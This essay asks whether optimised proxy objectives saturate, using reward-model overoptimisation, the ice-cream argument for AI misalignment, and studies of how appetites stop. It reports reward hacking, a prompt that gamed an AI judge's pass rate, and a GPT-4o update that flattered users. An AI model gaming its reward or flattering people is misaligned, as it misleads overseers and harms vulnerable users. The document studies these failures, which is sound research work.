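# Whether Optimised Proxy Objectives Saturate or Are Pursued Without Limit

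## Proxies, optimisation and the different meanings of saturation

A proxy is something measurable or learnable that a designer rewards, or that natural selection favours, in place of the true reward, which is what really matters. Animals and machine-learning systems both depend on proxies because the true reward usually takes too long or too many resources to check when making a decision. For example, an animal cannot wait to find out whether eating a berry improves its odds of leaving offspring.

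People disagree about what happens once a proxy becomes plentiful. Some expect pursuit of it to level off, much as hunger fades after a meal, and the proxy to then stop mattering. Others expect a more capable agent to push the proxy to extremes that its designers never anticipated or its ancestors never encountered. The disagreement is partly factual and partly verbal, because "saturation" has several different meanings.

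Sweetness is the standard biological example. Reed and McDaniel (2006) explain in *The Human Sweet Tooth* that sweetness works as a chemical signal for nourishing, safe food, because sugar carries calories and sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous. Most newborn mammals, including humans, prefer sweetness, according to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (2025). But the signal's reliability depends on the environment. Antifreeze is sweet and poisonous, and Reed and McDaniel note that it causes a large share of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs. Refined sugar and ice cream also weaken the link between sweetness and nourishing, safe food, though to a lesser degree.

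The machine-learning counterpart is a reward model's score. A company that wants a chatbot to give good answers collects human judgements about which of two answers is better, then trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model gives any answer a number, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high numbers. The number is the proxy, and the quality of the answer is the true reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* holds that even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how well the chatbot performs in use. Long, confident-sounding answers can score well without being more helpful, and so can answers that repeat a rare word fragment the reward model overrates.

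In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) put both cases in one scheme, along with school tests and peacock plumage. They argue that proxies go wrong because a proxy can only reflect a finite set of environments, which for an organism is its ancestral environment and for an AI system is its training environment. They also stress that a proxy often drifts from the goal without losing all connection to it. How far it drifts depends on what else constrains the system.

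### How optimisation acts on a proxy

A policy is an agent's rule for acting. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* describes a language model's policy as a probability distribution over possible replies to a prompt. Optimising a proxy means changing the policy so that it scores higher on that proxy. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the policy is pushed towards higher scores, whether by search, training or the agent's own capability.

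Best-of-n sampling is about the simplest way to optimise against a proxy. The model writes n answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. The model itself doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and receives scores, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Over many rounds, behaviour that was once extremely rare can become common.

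Researchers measure how far a model has moved using KL divergence, which is the average, over outputs from the new model, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. Zero means no change, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n if no two samples tie, and at most that otherwise. Four samples give about 0.64 nats and a thousand give about 5.9. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* points out that reaching 10 nats takes roughly 60,000 samples, so best-of-n suits only mild optimisation.

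However, ten nats of KL divergence from one method are not equivalent to ten from another. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable gain, and they warn against using KL to compare the two. It is still useful within a single method. Trainers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the model near its starting point, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe as standard.

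The general concern is known as Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's original remark was about statistical regularities that collapse when policymakers rely on them. Reward hacking is the machine-learning form, in which a policy does well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. Overoptimisation is the range in which the proxy score rises while the true reward falls.

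Two formal definitions of a proxy's relation to the true reward differ greatly in strength. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a reward function as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that some starting policy produces. This does not guarantee that the correlation will hold after optimisation changes the policy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) use a much stronger condition, calling a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Almost no proxy meets this standard. If all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only when one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance on which policy to choose.

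However, not every error in a proxy is harmful. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a score that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. The harmful errors are those that correlate with the behaviour that optimisation favours.

### The signal that shapes an agent and the drive it acquires

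An agent trained on a reward may well go on to pursue something else, and the difference matters for whether anything saturates.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a system trained with reward need not pursue reward. In one example, a person presses a button whenever a cleaning robot drops rubbish into a bin, and each press strengthens the computations that led to it. Those computations were about rubbish and bins, so the resulting robot may tidy without seeking button presses, even once it understands what the button does. Turner also argues from evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, copies of one's genes passed on through oneself and one's relatives) but did not produce creatures that pursue it. The evolution example shows that selecting for something does not always produce a system that pursues it, but does not show what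 any given AI system will pursue.

Turner limits the claim to algorithms that adjust the policy directly, without using a model of the world to plan, and grants that some textbook methods converge on maximising reward if they can try everything. Critics think there are many exceptions. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the essay, cites the writer Gwern's view that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms aim at reward. The dispute is unsettled, but either way the reward signal and the learned drive are separate things, and each may or may not have a limit.

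*Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the success metric by which it learned to want them. Once its training ends, an AI system stops learning but keeps acting on whatever drives training left in it. People never stop learning, so for them sweetness is both a drive left by natural selection and, within a lifetime, a signal from which a child learns to want particular biscuits.

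### What saturation can mean

Satiation is a temporary fall in wanting something, caused by having had it. According to *The psychological basis of reductions in food desire during satiety*, people are less likely to eat just after a meal, drink just after quenching a thirst, or take a drug just after taking it. A full person also likes the taste of the food less, but wanting falls much more than liking. Physiologists divide the effect into satiation, the process that ends a meal, and satiety, the fullness afterwards that delays the next one (*Hunger and Satiety Mechanisms and Their Potential Exploitation*).

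A set point is a target level from which deviations in either direction are bad. Body temperature is the familiar example, usually compared to a thermostat. A steady reading does not prove that there is a set point, because a level can also settle where opposing processes cancel out, without any target. *Population data provide evidence against the presence of a set point* describes this rival "balance point" model for haemoglobin.

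In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent has internal needs and a drive, D, which measures how far those needs are from their set point. The reward for a step is D before the step minus D after it. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the main result, that maximising this reward amounts to minimising deviation from the set point. Hunger fits this scheme only loosely, because someone who has eaten a little too much does not usually work to get hungry again. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) accordingly treats separately a one-sided drive, in which the agent reduces a shortage but does nothing to undo a surplus.

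A peaked preference concerns the intensity of the thing itself. Reed and McDaniel describe two kinds of taster, only the first of which has a peaked preference. The first kind likes sugar water more as its concentration rises to a middling level and less beyond that, so a drink can be too sweet at the first sip, before any satiation. For the second kind, liking rises and then levels off, and no drink is ever too sweet. The contrast is real, although Reed and McDaniel think two categories are too few.

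Bounded utility is a measure of value that never exceeds some ceiling, though more may always be slightly better. A plateau is a level beyond which further optimisation brings no more of a quantity, whatever the agent wants. For the second kind of taster, liking reaches a plateau as the sugar increases. A sprinter's times also reach a plateau after years of training, even though the sprinter still wants to run faster.

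Each kind of saturation can occur without the other. Someone who never finds lemonade too sweet can still get full, while someone who sends back a glass because it is too sweet may want a fourth glass when the sweetness is right.

### Three value curves

Suppose three agents can obtain a good without giving up anything else, and each maximises a different function of the amount x that it has. The first maximises x itself. The second maximises 1 − e^(−x), which keeps rising towards 1 but never reaches it. The third maximises −(x − 2)², which is highest at x = 2 and falls on either side.

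| Amount of x | x | 1 − e^(−x) | −(x − 2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.632 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.865 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.982 | −4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.99995 | −64 |

The agent whose value is x takes all it can get, and so does the agent whose value has a ceiling. At x = 10 the second agent already has 0.99995 of its ceiling value, but eleven units are still worth more than ten, and it gives up nothing by taking another. Only the agent whose value has a peak stops. It takes two units, and if it had ten it would discard eight.

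A ceiling on value therefore gives an agent no reason to stop, but it makes the next unit worth so little that a small cost or risk outweighs it. If each unit costs 0.01, the agent with the ceiling stops at about x = 4.6, while the agent with value x carries on at any price below 1. Suppose instead that each agent, at x = 10, is offered a gamble that either doubles its holding or loses everything. The agent with value x accepts whenever the chance of losing is below one half, while the agent with the ceiling accepts only if that chance is below about 1 in 22,000. Without the cost or the risk, the two agents behave alike.

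A curve that rises and then runs exactly flat is a slightly different case. Once a maximiser reaches the flat part, it is indifferent between continuing and stopping, so even a small side benefit of having more can lead it to continue.

The points above concern ideal maximisers, and real learning systems can do worse. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports an example from a small simulated world in which an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, the agent earned a homeostatic reward for relieving three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Metoyer proved that this second reward could never total more than 0.75 in an episode, since an agent cannot relieve more need than it starts with. Some agents also had an extra action that reset the needs to zero. Training produced a working solution in 2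 of 80 runs with this action and in 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, the counts were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20.

The ceiling worked in theory. On every layout that Metoyer sampled, some route that finished the task was worth more than 0.75, and the best routes found used the reset once or twice and then finished. The agents never learned this, and their behaviour stayed close to random. The remedy was again a penalty, and subtracting 0.1 for each reset restored the solution in every run on the first task, where it was tested. The experiment covers one learning algorithm in two toy worlds. It gives little support to the claim that agents pursue bounded rewards without limit, since these agents hardly pursued reward at all. It is good evidence, though, against relying on a proved ceiling to keep a learner on its task.

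### Intensity, amount, duration and certainty

A peaked preference limits an agent only in the dimension where the peak lies, so a preference can be peaked in intensity and still unlimited in amount. An agent that values each portion at 1 − (s − 2)², where s is sweetness, will never want a portion sweeter than s = 2. But if the values of its portions add up, n portions at s = 2 are worth n, and it wants as many as it can get.

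If the amount is also capped, so that no day can be worth more than 1, a thousand days can still be worth up to a thousand, and the agent has reason to want its supply to last. Discounting the future can limit the total. If each day counts for 99 per cent of the day before, the total can never pass 100. But that only restores a ceiling, and the earlier agent with a ceiling kept taking more. Like the daily cap, Metoyer's limit of 0.75 applied to a single episode, and the needs started afresh in the next.

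An agent that has no other way to gain can still gain by becoming more certain of its result. If the most it can get is 1, and it expects to get it with a probability of 99 per cent, it does a little better at 99.9 per cent and a little better again at 99.99. This arithmetic is hard to avoid for anything that maximises expected value, though whether it is enough to make a whole agent insatiable is a separate question. People show a mild form of the same behaviour. A householder who wants the living room at 21 degrees does not want it at 40, but does want it at 21 next winter too, and may pay for a second boiler in case the first one fails.

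Claims that a drive "saturates" usually rest on one of these dimensions. For example, fullness limits how much a person eats at a sitting, but not necessarily how much they eat in a year or store in the cellar.

### Three questions in place of one

Whether a proxy saturates is best asked as three questions, because the answers can differ in a single case.

- *Does the drive stop?* This concerns what the agent itself pursues, and the answer may be yes for intensity and no for amount or certainty. Sometimes there is no drive to ask about. Best-of-n sampling wants nothing, and it stops when someone has fixed n.
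- *Does the proxy score stop rising?* A score can reach a plateau because the scale runs out or because the optimiser cannot find anything better, and neither tells us that the agent has had enough. The reverse also happens: a person who is full puts down the spoon while the next bowl would taste just as sweet.
- *Does the true reward stop rising, or fall?* Here the proxy score is a poor witness. Wahi reports that a revised prompt raised one AI judge's pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying the judge's favourite vocabulary, while the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Gao and colleagues watched the true reward rise at first and then fall as optimisation continued. A product can go the same way. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that endorsed almost anything users told it, and withdrew it on 28 April; the training run, as Lambert, in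 *Lecture 9*, recounts, had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

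## The argument from sweetness and ice cream

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Part of their case is that such an AI would want things its makers never intended, and their main evidence is what happened to human tastes. The fullest version of this argument, in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* on the book's website, has four steps.

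The first step is that selection tends to produce simple stand-ins for a goal instead of the goal itself. Squirrels hoard nuts, which helps them survive the winter and breed in spring. A squirrel that hoarded as part of a plan to have offspring would need a brain that understood winter, eating, mating and the links between them. Squirrels' ancestors had to get through the winter without such a brain, so selection favoured animals with a bare urge to hide nuts. The urge is crude, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention a handful of studies in which squirrels failed to recover more than 70 per cent of what they hid. Beavers have a similarly crude urge to plug holes when they hear running water, and they ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced.

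Human taste buds have a similar history. Our ancestors had to eat before they could think about nutrition, and genes could more easily connect an existing reward system to the taste of sugar than to a concept nobody had yet.

The second step is that the stand-ins worked where they evolved. Sweet food was usually nourishing, and well-nourished people had more surviving children. The third is that intelligence and technology widen the options. Shoppers can choose from thousands of foods designed to taste good, many more than the fruit, honey and meat available to a forager. The fourth is that the new options people like most are far from the original target. Yudkowsky and Soares write that today's tastiest foods are actively unhealthy, and that eating only those would make it harder to find a mate and have children. They grant that knowing about nutrition sometimes changes what people eat.

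Yudkowsky and Soares then apply the argument to machines. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to improve its score, also reinforces whatever works soonest. They suspect that chatbots' flattery is an urge like the squirrel's. The training data did not clearly separate helping users from getting users to say they had been helped, and the resulting urge harms users who are close to psychosis. They think an AI with far more intelligence and far more options would steer towards something that looks pointless to us and cause human extinction as a side effect.

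Most of the biology in the first three steps is fairly uncontroversial. The fourth step is harder to assess, because "far from the original target" could mean that the favourite is extreme or that it is hard to foresee. Yudkowsky's older version of the ice cream example relied on the favourite being extreme.

### Honey and animal fat

In that older version, nothing in the ancestral environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream does. In a 2023 forum discussion, a commenter replied that this was clearly false, because our ancestors had both honey and animal fat and could have poured one over the other. The commenter's figures for the ingredients are below, along with the two mixtures they imply if we assume honey contains no salt.

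| Food | Sugar | Fat | Salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | about 20% | about 10% | 0.08% |
| Honey | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Animal fat | 0% | 100% | 0.15% |
| Half honey, half fat | 41% | 50% | 0.075% |
| 30% honey, 70% fat | 25% | 70% | 0.105% |

The half-and-half mixture has at least twice as much sugar as ice cream and five times as much fat. The fattier mixture also has more salt than ice cream. If people always preferred food with more sugar, fat and salt, they would choose honeyed fat over ice cream, but they generally buy ice cream. The commenter also cited an experiment in which people's favourite ice cream was about 15 per cent sugar and 15 per cent fat, which is much less sweet than ice cream can be made.

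Yudkowsky conceded the point and recast the example. People came to prefer ice cream, which did not exist in the ancestral environment and lacks the micronutrients that ancestral high-calorie foods reliably supplied. It resembles scarce and valuable foods only in some respects, and makers can even replace the sugar with allulose, a low-calorie substitute. It also has to be frozen, which has no obvious connection to anything our ancestors needed. Yudkowsky now claimed that no simple method would have picked out ice cream in advance. He thought this made the analogy more meaningful, though harder to explain to a general audience.

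The book uses the revised version, in which aliens who had studied human evolution closely would wrongly predict that we want raw bear fat covered in honey and sprinkled with salt flakes. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the related example of people who deliberately consume sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. Sucralose clearly separates sweetness, the proxy, from the calories it stood for. But many people choose it to avoid sugar, so they are also using their knowledge of nutrition.

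The concession changes what the example is evidence for. The example was originally about a proxy pushed to an intensity not found in nature. But the food people prefer, ice cream, has half the sugar and a fifth of the fat of something they could have made from honey and animal fat.

### Why the cold might matter

Nobody in the exchange knew why people prefer ice cream to honeyed fat. One participant speculated that humans evolved to reject food that tastes too sweet, at least in quantity. Melted ice cream and lukewarm cola both taste far too sweet, so chilling them may avoid the rejection while the body still receives, and is rewarded by, all of the sugar. Flat cola also tastes too sweet, which suggests that the bubbles have a similar effect. Someone else thought attention might be enough to explain it, because a drinker who notices the cold or the fizz notices the sweetness less. Another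 participant asked what harm a dislike of very sweet food would have prevented. The suggested answer, weight gain and diabetes, was also a guess.

The claim about temperature has decent support. Newser's *Refrigeration changed food in unexpected ways* quotes the writer Nicola Twilley, who explains that the receptors for sweet, bitter and savory tastes send only a very weak signal once food cools the tongue below 59°F (15°C). Manufacturers therefore add more sugar to foods that people will eat cold. According to WFIU's *When a sweet tooth meets a numb tongue* (2024), the tongue also registers progressively less taste as a person eats more ice cream. This evidence does not show that humans evolved to reject sweetness, or that sugar in the bloodstream is what makes ice cream rewarding.

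A rival explanation doesn't require any such rejection. The review *Cold pleasure. Why we like ice drinks, ice-lollies and ice cream* (2013) argues that people like having a cold mouth because cooling is associated with quenching thirst. On that view, ice cream appeals to thirst as well as to our need for calories, and aliens who had studied only our need for calories would have missed the role of thirst.

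If the "too sweet" hypothesis is right, it poses a problem for anyone who hopes that drives limit themselves. A preference for sweetness can peak at a moderate level without limiting how much sugar people eat, because they still want the same sweetness when food is chilled, and it then takes more sugar to produce it.

### The bear-fat tasting

In November 2025 Alice Liu tested the aliens' prediction on fellow participants at Inkhaven, a gathering of bloggers. Liu's account appeared online as *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) and in print in *The Loop* (2025), a magazine made at the event. Liu bought rendered bear fat, because raw fat might carry parasites, and served it with honey and salt flakes on bread and crackers.

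About ten people came, and the six who filled in a survey all gave the snack at least 7 out of 10. Two liked it more than ice cream, three liked it less and one rated them equally. Both foods averaged 8.5. Liu, who gave the snack 6 or 7, acknowledged that the sample was very biased. The tasters had chosen to try bear fat, may have enjoyed the novelty, and were comparing it with ice cream from memory.

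Yudkowsky was unconvinced, noting that the snack is not a popular treat in supermarkets. He guessed that some of his followers were determined to prove him wrong, or had never liked ice cream much. Others replied that bears are dangerous and hard to farm, so the lack of a market is weak evidence about the taste. That explains why supermarkets don't sell bear fat, but lard and beef tallow are cheap, and honeyed tallow isn't a popular treat either. One commenter thought the reason was digestion, since a bowl of pure fat makes people feel sick, whereas the fat in cream is already dispersed in water. Another had often drunk 150 ml of olive oil and reported that it was fine if sipped slowly. The first commenter also argued that aliens who spent five minutes thinking about farming would have guessed cream and plant sugar. That is much easier to say when one already knows about ice cream, and the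 guess still omits freezing.

Six volunteers are too few to show what people in general would like, but the tasting separates two predictions that the book conflates. Aliens who predicted that people would enjoy honeyed fat if given it did fairly well, while those who predicted that people would produce it by the tonne did badly. Liu thinks the second failure is enough to sustain Yudkowsky's argument, because the argument depends on what an AI would do in practice.

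One commenter found a problem with that defence. If people really prefer bear fat and eat ice cream only because bears are hard to farm, they would switch to bear fat as they became more powerful, which is what the aliens predicted. But the argument depends on an agent's choices becoming harder to predict as its power grows.

*The Loop* also reports a dinner-party experiment relevant to the aliens' method. Americans' median potassium intake is about 2,400 mg a day, well short of the recommended 4,700. Fifteen guests tasted orange juice with 0, 200, 400 or 600 mg of potassium added per cup, and their average ratings were 6.2, 6.4, 6.0 and 5.5. The differences were not statistically significant, and individuals disagreed widely, with one guest giving the strongest juice a 9 and another a 2. The study is tiny, but it illustrates that we can't tell from a shortage of a nutrient how much of it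 a person will want in a drink.

### Evolution, training and dog breeding

Even a perfect example about food would be relevant to AI only if AI training resembles evolution in the right way. Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that it does not, in response to a podcast in which Yudkowsky had used the ice cream example.

Pope argues that liking ice cream is the expected result of reinforcement learning. A person eats some, the brain's reward circuits respond, and the person becomes more likely to eat it again. Each modern person is a new learner whose training included ice cream, so this is not misgeneralisation, in which someone learns in one environment and then behaves oddly in another, as a forager might after moving to a city. Evolution shaped the reward circuits but had no further influence on what each person learned.

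AI developers are in a better position because they choose the training data and what to reward, and can change both when they see something going wrong. Pope therefore concludes that they should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, but doesn't think this will be easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know.

Several people replied that this concedes most of Yudkowsky's point. One asked whether the proposal was simply to use the true reward function, which nobody knows how to write down. Another pointed out that a deployed AI encounters situations its developers never reviewed. If it is still learning then, its developers, like evolution, have set the mechanism that assigns rewards but not the individual rewards. A third suggested that developers could avoid this problem by turning off learning during deployment, logging situations that surprise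 the system, adding them to a simulator, and retraining it in batches.

Batch retraining should help with drives that would otherwise form after release. It helps less with drives that form during training because the judge rates the behaviour highly. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how easily developers can miss a bad result. Pope seems right about the mechanism, and right that developers have tools evolution lacked. But "don't reward bad actions" only helps developers who can recognise bad actions, and a reward model is a proxy for that judgement.

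A later critic of the book suggested dog breeding as a better comparison. Breeders control their animals' environment and decide which of them reproduce, much as developers control data and rewards. The results are fairly reassuring. Dogs respond to human faces with a surge of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. They have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of stress hormone than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The critic expects gradient descent to do better still, because it uses every example to adjust every parameter, whereas breeding depends on chance mutations. A language model can also represent an idea like human welfare, which no dog's genome encodes.

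The critic also objected to the comparison, arguing that a superintelligent dog might decide to replace us with owners who played with it more. Breeders have problems with proxies too, because controlling the selection criterion doesn't guarantee that it is a good one. Selecting pugs for flat faces also gave them breathing problems that nobody would have chosen.

Some critics object to arguing from analogies at all. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers vague theoretical arguments, and lengthy parables to illustrate them, where readers would expect evidence. They are not neutral, since by their own account critics tell them their work will destroy the world. Their complaint is still fair when applied to the ice cream example. One example can show that selection sometimes produces a drive nobody would have predicted, but we can't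 infer from it how often training will do so.

### Unpredictable favourites and unlimited pursuit

Another reader of Pope's essay thought that machine-learning practitioners would have predicted some failure of this kind from the way evolution "trains" its creatures. The reader added that they might not have predicted that the failure would be soft, in that people do not eat ice cream until they die.

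This remark matters more for the question of saturation than anything else in the exchange. Sugar is cheap, and a person who wanted as much sweetness as possible could eat it from the bag, but hardly anyone does. One participant who had tried cooked fat with salt or honey said it was really good at first but soon stopped being good. Another used to eat sweets without restraint, felt terrible after some especially large binges, and gradually lost the taste for them. The second case fits Pope's picture of people as lifelong learners, but an AI whose training has ended would have no such chance to lose its taste for what it likes most.

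Whether a favourite is predictable is therefore a separate question from whether an agent pursues it without limit, since an agent can want a modest amount of something bizarre or an endless amount of something obvious. The ice cream case is reasonable evidence that favourites are hard to predict, though the bear-fat tasting weakens it somewhat. It is poor evidence for unlimited pursuit, because the people in it mostly behave as though they want only a limited amount.

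The strangeness of an AI's wants is not enough to support Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion about extinction, since an AI with a strange but easily satisfied want might leave most of the world alone. They argue separately, without relying on the ice cream example, that an AI's wants would not be satisfiable. A limited want can also do harm. For example, a chatbot with a limited drive to flatter can still hurt someone who is losing touch with reality if it flatters them at the wrong moment.

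Human moderation also doesn't show that an AI would be moderate. People stop eating ice cream because they are full, want to stay healthy and have other things to do, and a machine trained on some proxy might have no equivalent of any of these. Some other human drives are much less limited than appetite. People's options are also still narrow. One commenter on the tasting expected that humans who could engineer any food and redesign their own taste buds would choose something much weirder than ice cream, and might eventually give up food for simulated eating. They could then redesign fullness too. This is speculation, and it can't be tested by observing people today, because they still get full.

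## How appetites stop

People stop eating for several reasons. A drink can be too sweet to enjoy, and a flavour can become boring halfway through a meal. Food in the stomach and intestine sets off signals that end the meal. Over weeks and months, the body's fat stores raise or lower appetite. Researchers have studied these mechanisms separately, and in some cases have seen what happens when one is missing. That makes eating a good test of whether the limit on a drive comes from the pleasure itself or from something added to it.

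### Liking and sweetness

A peak in liking is the limit most closely tied to pleasure, because it can apply from the first sip. Iatridi, Hayes and Yeomans (2019), in *Quantifying Sweet Taste Liker Phenotypes*, looked for such a peak in 148 young adults at the University of Sussex. Participants tasted water and seven sugar solutions, with about 1 to 34 grams of sugar per 100 ml. They swirled each sample for ten seconds, spat it out and rated it from −50 (dislike extremely) to +50 (like extremely). Because they swallowed almost nothing, fullness had little chance to affect the ratings.

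The researchers used a statistical method that groups people with similar curves. After setting aside two people with erratic ratings, they found three patterns:

| Pattern | Participants | Liking as sugar increases |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet likers | 46 (31.5%) | Rises |
| Inverted U | 73 (50%) | Rises to a peak at about 8.6 g per 100 ml, then falls |
| Sweet dislikers | 27 (18.5%) | Falls |

The peak is common but not universal, and it is shallow. People in the main inverted-U group rated their favourite solution only 8.9 on average, and rated both the weakest and the strongest close to zero. On average, they were indifferent to the strongest solution rather than repelled by it.

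The results for the sweet likers are harder to interpret. Twenty-two of the 46 liked a weaker solution more than the strongest one. As a group, those 22 rated the strongest solution 25.3 and the next strongest 30.6. The other 24 liked the strongest solution best, but it had less than half as much sugar as honey, so some of their ratings might peak at a higher concentration.

The peak doesn't seem to be at a fixed level either. *Effects of Sweet-Liking on Body Composition Depend on Age and Lifestyle* compared the British participants with 126 Americans, and the American inverted-U group preferred a solution with twice as much sugar.

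The label "disliker" can also be misleading, because many studies sort people into only two groups. *Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards* (2026) classed 72 of 100 participants as dislikers based on their ratings of the strongest solution. But these participants' average liking rose from 8.3 for the weakest solution to 15.3 for the middle one, before falling to −16.4 for the strongest. Most people labelled dislikers in such studies may like moderate sweetness.

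Iatridi and colleagues found no difference in body mass index (weight divided by height squared) among their three groups. If a peak in liking limited how much people ate, we might expect sweet likers to be heavier than everyone else. This is a weak test because the participants were young and mostly lean, but the result fits the earlier point that people can prefer a particular intensity of something without any limit on how much of it they want.

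### Boredom with one flavour

Sensory-specific satiety is the decline in a food's pleasantness as a person eats it, compared with foods that taste, smell or feel different. It helps to end a meal and explains why people often have room for dessert after their main course. *Sensory specific satiety* cites an experiment in which people ate 60 per cent more in a four-course meal than in a single-course one. The decline also occurs in patients with amnesia who don't remember having just eaten, so it doesn't depend on people deciding they have had enough.

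The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls came across the effect while recording from a neuron in a monkey's hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps control appetite. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* recounts that the neuron responded to a sweet taste and stopped responding once the monkey was full. When Rolls then took a peanut from his pocket, the neuron responded strongly to the sight of it. Researchers later found that some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies behind the eyes, stop responding to a food once the animal has had its fill of it but still respond to other foods.

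This mechanism limits how much we eat of each flavour, but not how much we eat in total. That probably served our ancestors well, since a varied diet is usually nutritionally adequate. It works less well in a supermarket, where many flavours are always available. *Effect of food variety on intake of a meal* reports growing evidence that people who eat a wider variety of foods, other than fruit and vegetables, gain more weight and body fat.

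Variety can increase eating even when the nutrients stay the same. Rats ate more of a single diet when it came with several different smells, according to *How the Sea Salt Chocolate Cookie Became a Thing* (2026). The article suggests that contrasting flavours within one food, such as salt and chocolate, could keep renewing a person's interest in it. This is plausible, but its evidence mostly concerns separate foods.

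### Food that never reaches the intestine

In sham feeding, an animal tastes, chews and swallows food normally, but the food drains out through a tube before the body can absorb it. The animal gets the pleasure of eating without most of its usual after-effects.

Gibbs, Maddison and Rolls fitted four monkeys with two tubes each, one in the stomach and one at the start of the small intestine (*Satiety Role of the Small Intestine Examined in Sham-Feeding Rhesus Monkeys*, 1981). After a night without food, the monkeys could drink a chocolate-flavoured liquid meal from a spout for 40 minutes. The researchers could close both tubes or open either one.

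| Condition | Average intake in 40 minutes |
|---|---|
| Both tubes closed | about 300 ml |
| Intestinal tube open | 596 ml |
| Stomach tube open | 887 ml |

With both tubes closed, the monkeys drank fast for five minutes and had almost finished after ten. They then groomed themselves, looked around and appeared to fall asleep. With the stomach tube open, they started at about the same speed but kept going for nearly the whole test. They rarely paused for more than a minute and did almost nothing else. Opening the intestinal tube had a smaller effect, perhaps because about a third of the food stayed in the stomach.

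The researchers then restored part of the missing feedback. While the stomach tube was open, they put 40 ml of the liquid food directly into the small intestine. This was only about 15 per cent of a normal meal, but all four monkeys stopped eating and went through their usual routine of grooming and apparent sleep. The same volume of salt water had little or no effect. Twenty millilitres of food made no significant difference, while 60 ml suppressed eating for the rest of the test. The monkeys went on eating eagerly for several minutes after each infusion ended, so they probably didn't stop because of discomfort.

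Similar experiments on rats identified one of the signals. *Gibbs and Smith and CCK Satiation* (Smith and Gibbs, 2014) describes sham-feeding rats that, after 17 hours without food, did not stop eating during a two-hour test. They stopped if the researchers put food into the intestine or injected cholecystokinin (CCK), a hormone that the intestine releases when food arrives. Thirst works in much the same way. *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation* reports that animals whose water drains out drink far more than they need, and that many continue until they seem tired. In the most extreme case, which Gibbs and colleagues cite, blowflies with cut abdominal nerves ate until they burst.

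These results are good evidence that the pleasure of eating doesn't itself limit how much animals eat. The monkeys had the same food at the same sweetness in every condition. They also had only one flavour, which should have made boredom as likely as possible, and they still ate almost three times their usual meal. Boredom may have had some effect, as their eating slowed towards the end of the test.

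Learning affects how much animals sham feed, at least in rats. *Meal Patterns and Food Choices of Female Rats Fed a Cafeteria-Style Diet* notes that a rat's first sham meal is about as large as a normal one, and that intake rises only over later tests. Presumably the rat has learned how much of a food is usually enough, and has to learn that this no longer applies. Animals might also learn that sham food is worthless and lose interest in it. One dog in a 1951 study did, but Gibbs and colleagues saw no such decline in monkeys they tested repeatedly over a year.

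The signals that end a meal are themselves a proxy for the nourishment an animal absorbs, because they arise before the body has absorbed most of the food. Koopmans (1978), in *Regulation of Food Intake During Long-Term Loss of Food from the Intestines*, studied rats that lost a substantial part of their food from the intestine. Rats adjust to diluted food within a day, but for five days these rats did not eat more to make up the loss. An appetite can therefore stop before the animal has absorbed enough, even when the signals that end a meal are intact.

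### Body fat and leptin

Signals from the gut last for hours at most. Leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, works over a longer period. People with more fat have more leptin in their blood, and leptin acts on the hypothalamus to reduce appetite. When fat stores run down or a person fasts, leptin falls and appetite rises.

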